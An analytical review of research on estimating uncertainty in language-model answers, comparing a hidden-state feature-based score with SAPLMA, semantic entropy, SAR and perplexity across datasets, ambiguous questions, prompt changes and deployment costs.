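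The size of a lead sometimes depends on the metric. For Llama on Qasper, the feature-based score beat SAPLMA by 5.0 points of PRR but only 0.6 points of AUROC. The two scores put almost the same number of pairs in the right order, so most of the difference in PRR must come from where the misplaced answers fall in the ranking. The feature-based score would have fewer errors among the answers it rates most certain if the metric is retention PRR, or fewer correct answers among those rejected first if it is half-curve PRR. Bakman and colleagues don't specify where their curve stops, so a developer can't tell which of these advantages to expect.

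### The failure on long stories

Bakman and colleagues say Mistral did poorly because 13.3% of the stories exceed its context limit. They add that a model can become unreliable even on inputs shorter than its official limit.

The explanation is plausible because it roughly accounts for the measured AUROC of 65. Suppose the score has no information for the stories that are too long and an AUROC of 71, its value with Qwen, for the rest. If errors are equally common in both groups, the overall AUROC would be 66 to 68, depending on how far the long stories also push the scores out of their usual range. An unlucky choice of labelled answers is a less likely cause, because the PRR stayed between 38 and 40 when Bakman and colleagues used 64, 128 or 256 labelled answers.

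But the long stories didn't cause the same trouble for other methods. SAPLMA, which also uses Mistral's hidden states, had a PRR of 53.8, and eccentricity, which uses only text, had the highest at 55.5. Recomputing the scores without the long stories would test the explanation directly, but Bakman and colleagues don't report doing so.

### The combination and its best feature

Combining the three features did not reliably beat using the best one alone. Each cell gives the PRR of the combination, then that of the best single feature:

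| Model | Qasper | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9, honesty 62.0 | 66.6, comprehension 66.8 | 59.7, honesty 56.7 |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | 59.6, reliance 60.7 | 54.2, honesty 54.9 | 38.5, honesty 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5, honesty 52.9 | 62.6, comprehension 61.8 | 51.0, comprehension 56.9 |

The combination won five of the nine comparisons, and its average lead across all nine was only 0.6 points. Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that it adds little and say its purpose is stability, because the best feature changes from one setting to the next.

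This is a reasonable defence, since a developer doesn't know the best feature in advance. Always using the honesty feature, which is the best on average, would give a PRR of 50.2, which is 7 points below the combination and also below SAPLMA. A developer with labelled answers could do better by choosing the feature that works best on them. Bakman and colleagues don't report how well this would work, so it is unclear how much fitting weights improves on choosing a single feature.

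The fitting procedure could have avoided the 5.9-point loss for Qwen on NarrativeQA by using the comprehension feature alone, since a weight of 1 removes a feature from the score. Either the weights that suited the labelled answers didn't suit the test questions, or minimising cross-entropy favoured weights with a lower PRR.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Bakman and colleagues also trained the feature-based score and SAPLMA on each dataset and tested them on the other two. They found that the feature-based score was more robust to the change of dataset. This makes sense because it fits only three weights, while SAPLMA's first layer alone has about a million on a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

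Developers with unfamiliar questions could also use perplexity or SAR, which need no labelled answers and so can't be trained on the wrong data. The feature-based score is worth using on new questions only if it still beats these methods there, and the fact that its performance dropped less than SAPLMA's doesn't show that it does. The shift was also fairly mild, because all three datasets ask questions about a supplied text, and the prompt and judge stayed the same.

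Bakman and colleagues suggest that combining features also helps under distribution shift. But they tested the single features only on the dataset used for training, so this remains a conjecture.

### An independent test of the honesty direction

Braun and colleagues used the method as one of the baselines for their U-Space score. They cite it as "Bakman et al., 2026", which is the same paper in the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

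The U-Space experiments used larger models than the original test, and these models reason before answering. The questions came without passages, so the experiments could use only the honesty direction. As described, they also score a new response by the difference between its hidden states after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, whereas Bakman and colleagues use the hidden state under the standard prompt. The U-Space method is closer to measuring an actual gap, but it takes two extra runs per response.

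They gave the honesty direction as many labelled responses as their linear probes. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four benchmarks, without controlling for length. The rows for trained methods come from one run, and the others are averages of three:

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty direction, same benchmark | 73.9 | 66.7 | 65.2 |
| Honesty direction, another benchmark | 70.1 | 63.3 | 54.7 |
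| Linear probe, same benchmark | 81.0 | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| Linear probe, another benchmark | 64.9 | 65.9 | 61.6 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 68.3 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| Average token entropy | 68.3 | 72.8 | 60.8 |
| Number of tokens in the response | 70.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 |

With the same number of labels, an ordinary linear probe beat the honesty direction by 7 to 13 points on familiar questions. Bakman and colleagues did not include such a probe in their comparison. The closest method they tested uses the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, and the three features usually beat it.

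When the benchmark changed, the honesty direction lost 3 to 11 points, while the linear probe lost 13 to 16. (Braun and colleagues put the honesty direction's largest loss at 8.0 points in their text, but their table shows 10.5 for Magistral.) But the honesty direction started so much lower that, after the change, it beat the linear probe only on Gemma.

Results also varied greatly between benchmarks. On Qwen3.5, the honesty direction had an AUROC of 80 when Braun and colleagues trained and tested it on MMLU-Pro's exam questions. On SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions, its AUROC was 50, no better than guessing, even though they had trained it on other questions from that benchmark.

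Much of the direction's signal came from response length. With length controlled, its AUROC over three runs fell to 66.2 on Gemma, 63.5 on Qwen and 60.2 on Magistral. Token entropy, which needs no labels, did equally well on Gemma and better on the other two models.

These results show that the honesty direction, the best single feature on average with passages, has no general advantage over simpler methods. They don't refute the three-feature score, because its other two features can't work without a passage and the short answers in Bakman and colleagues' experiments are very different from long reasoning.

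### Questions with several answers and ambiguous questions

Most questions in Bakman and colleagues' datasets have a definite answer in the text. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, show how much the ranking of uncertainty scores depends on the kind of question asked. They had GPT-5 rewrite each of 539 questions in three ways and had people check the results. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers (for example, by asking for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and the third lacks information needed to answer it.

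They tested 16 scores based on output alone, on models ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. Their PRR follows the rejection curve until 75% of the answers are gone, so it is yet another version of the metric. These are the averages over five models for seven of the scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
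|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Token entropy times Bayes risk | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Entropy over sampled wordings | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |

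Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning among samples, ranked first when each question had one right answer but 11th of 16 when questions had several. Stated confidence dropped from second place to last place. Across all three kinds of question, the best score outperformed the probability of a single answer by only 0.011, so drawing extra samples helped very little.

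A model may spread its probability over several right answers, and its samples then disagree, just as they would if it lacked the answer. On ambiguous questions, however, the models almost never asked for clarification and tended to answer one interpretation consistently, so their uncertainty looked low.

Part of the drop on ambiguous questions may come from the evaluation. Goloburda and colleagues count an answer to an ambiguous question as wrong unless the model asks for clarification, so adding these questions greatly lowers accuracy, which affects a PRR computed over only part of the curve. Lower accuracy can't explain the drop on questions with several right answers, because the models were about as accurate on those as on questions with one.

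A second experiment tries to correct for ambiguity. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores. One version uses separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and weights them by the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. Another version uses ambiguity labels in place of these estimates. The PRR for Qwen3-14B, answering from memory, was:

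| Input | TriviaQA: score alone | TriviaQA: estimated ambiguity | TriviaQA: labelled ambiguity | AmbigQA: score alone | AmbigQA: estimated ambiguity | AmbigQA: labelled ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| SAR | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.739 | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.543 |
| Perplexity or similar, times Bayes risk | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.752 | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
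| Mutual information from repeated prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| All six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |

With estimated ambiguity, semantic entropy nearly closed its gap with the other scores on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores mix ambiguity with lack of knowledge, and that separating the two improves error detection.

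The labelled columns suggest a smaller effect. If ambiguity were responsible for the gains, the labels should help about as much as the estimates. But for mutual information on TriviaQA, the estimates raised the PRR from 0.204 to 0.568, while the labels left it almost unchanged. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more informative than a yes-or-no label. A simpler explanation is that the estimator, which uses uncertainty scores as inputs, also picks up whether the answer is likely to be wrong. When the network already had all six scores, adding the labels or the estimates raised the PRR by at most 0.02. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose the network settings using the same questions on which they report results, so all the trained results are somewhat inflated.

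Neither study tested the feature-based score or gave models passages to read, but the score has no feature for ambiguity. For example, a user might ask who the world champions are when the passage describes both the men's and women's World Cup finals. The model may read the passage well, rely on it and name one champion without mentioning the other. All three features would then probably indicate a reliable answer.

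### Prompts and thresholds in use

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues found that telling a model to sound confident lowered the PRR of many scores, and that thresholds set on one kind of question often failed on another. The study predates the feature-based score, which still needs the same tests.

Changes to the prompt are a particular concern for this score because it uses directions derived from instructions. Companies often tell a chatbot to answer only from the supplied documents, which is close to the instruction Bakman and colleagues used to find the reliance direction. Suppose adding this instruction raises the reliance activation of every answer by 1. Reliance has a multiplier of −0.6 in the earlier worked example, so the score for "Argentina" would fall from −1.1 to −1.7, and the estimated probability of an error from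 25% to 15%. The wrong answer would still rank as more uncertain than "Spain", whose estimate would fall from 12% to 7%, so PRR and AUROC, which depend only on ranking, would not change. But a system that flags answers above 20% would catch the error with the old prompt and miss it with the new one.

### Labels, samples and access

The methods in the main comparison have very different requirements:

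| Method | Average PRR | Labelled answers | Extra answers per question | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 57.3 | 256 | None | Hidden states |
| SAPLMA | 52.6 | 256 | None | Hidden states |
| Lookback Lens | 55.2 (HotpotQA only) | 256 | None | Attention weights |
| SAR | 48.8 | None | 5 | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | 46.1 | None | 5 | Token probabilities, or text alone |
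| Perplexity | 43.6 | None | None | Token probabilities |

(On HotpotQA, the feature-based score averaged 61.1.)

The feature-based score requires little compute for a developer who already has 256 labelled answers and an open model. Extracting the directions takes 1,280 runs, the same number a sampling method needs to draw five extra answers for each of only 256 questions.

Bakman and colleagues describe their method as substantially faster than sampling, but with a long passage the difference may be smaller than one would expect from the number of samples. If the software keeps its intermediate results for the passage, the model has to process the passage only once. With a passage of 10,000 tokens and answers of 20, generating five more answers adds only 100 tokens, plus the work of comparing the answers. SAR also needs no labels, which can cost more than computing time when an expert has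 to read a scientific paper to grade each answer.

If a company had only user feedback on its chatbot's answers, it could train SAPLMA, but to use the feature-based score it would have to write reference answers or leave out the comprehension feature.

Users of commercial models usually can't see hidden states or attention weights, so they can't compute the feature-based score. For them, asking the model how confident it is may work better than results on small models suggest. On questions with a single right answer, Goloburda and colleagues found that stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855 for GPT-4.1, about twice that for Llama-3.1-8B (0.427) and Gemma-3-12B (0.437). A ranking of methods on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters may therefore differ considerably on larger ones.
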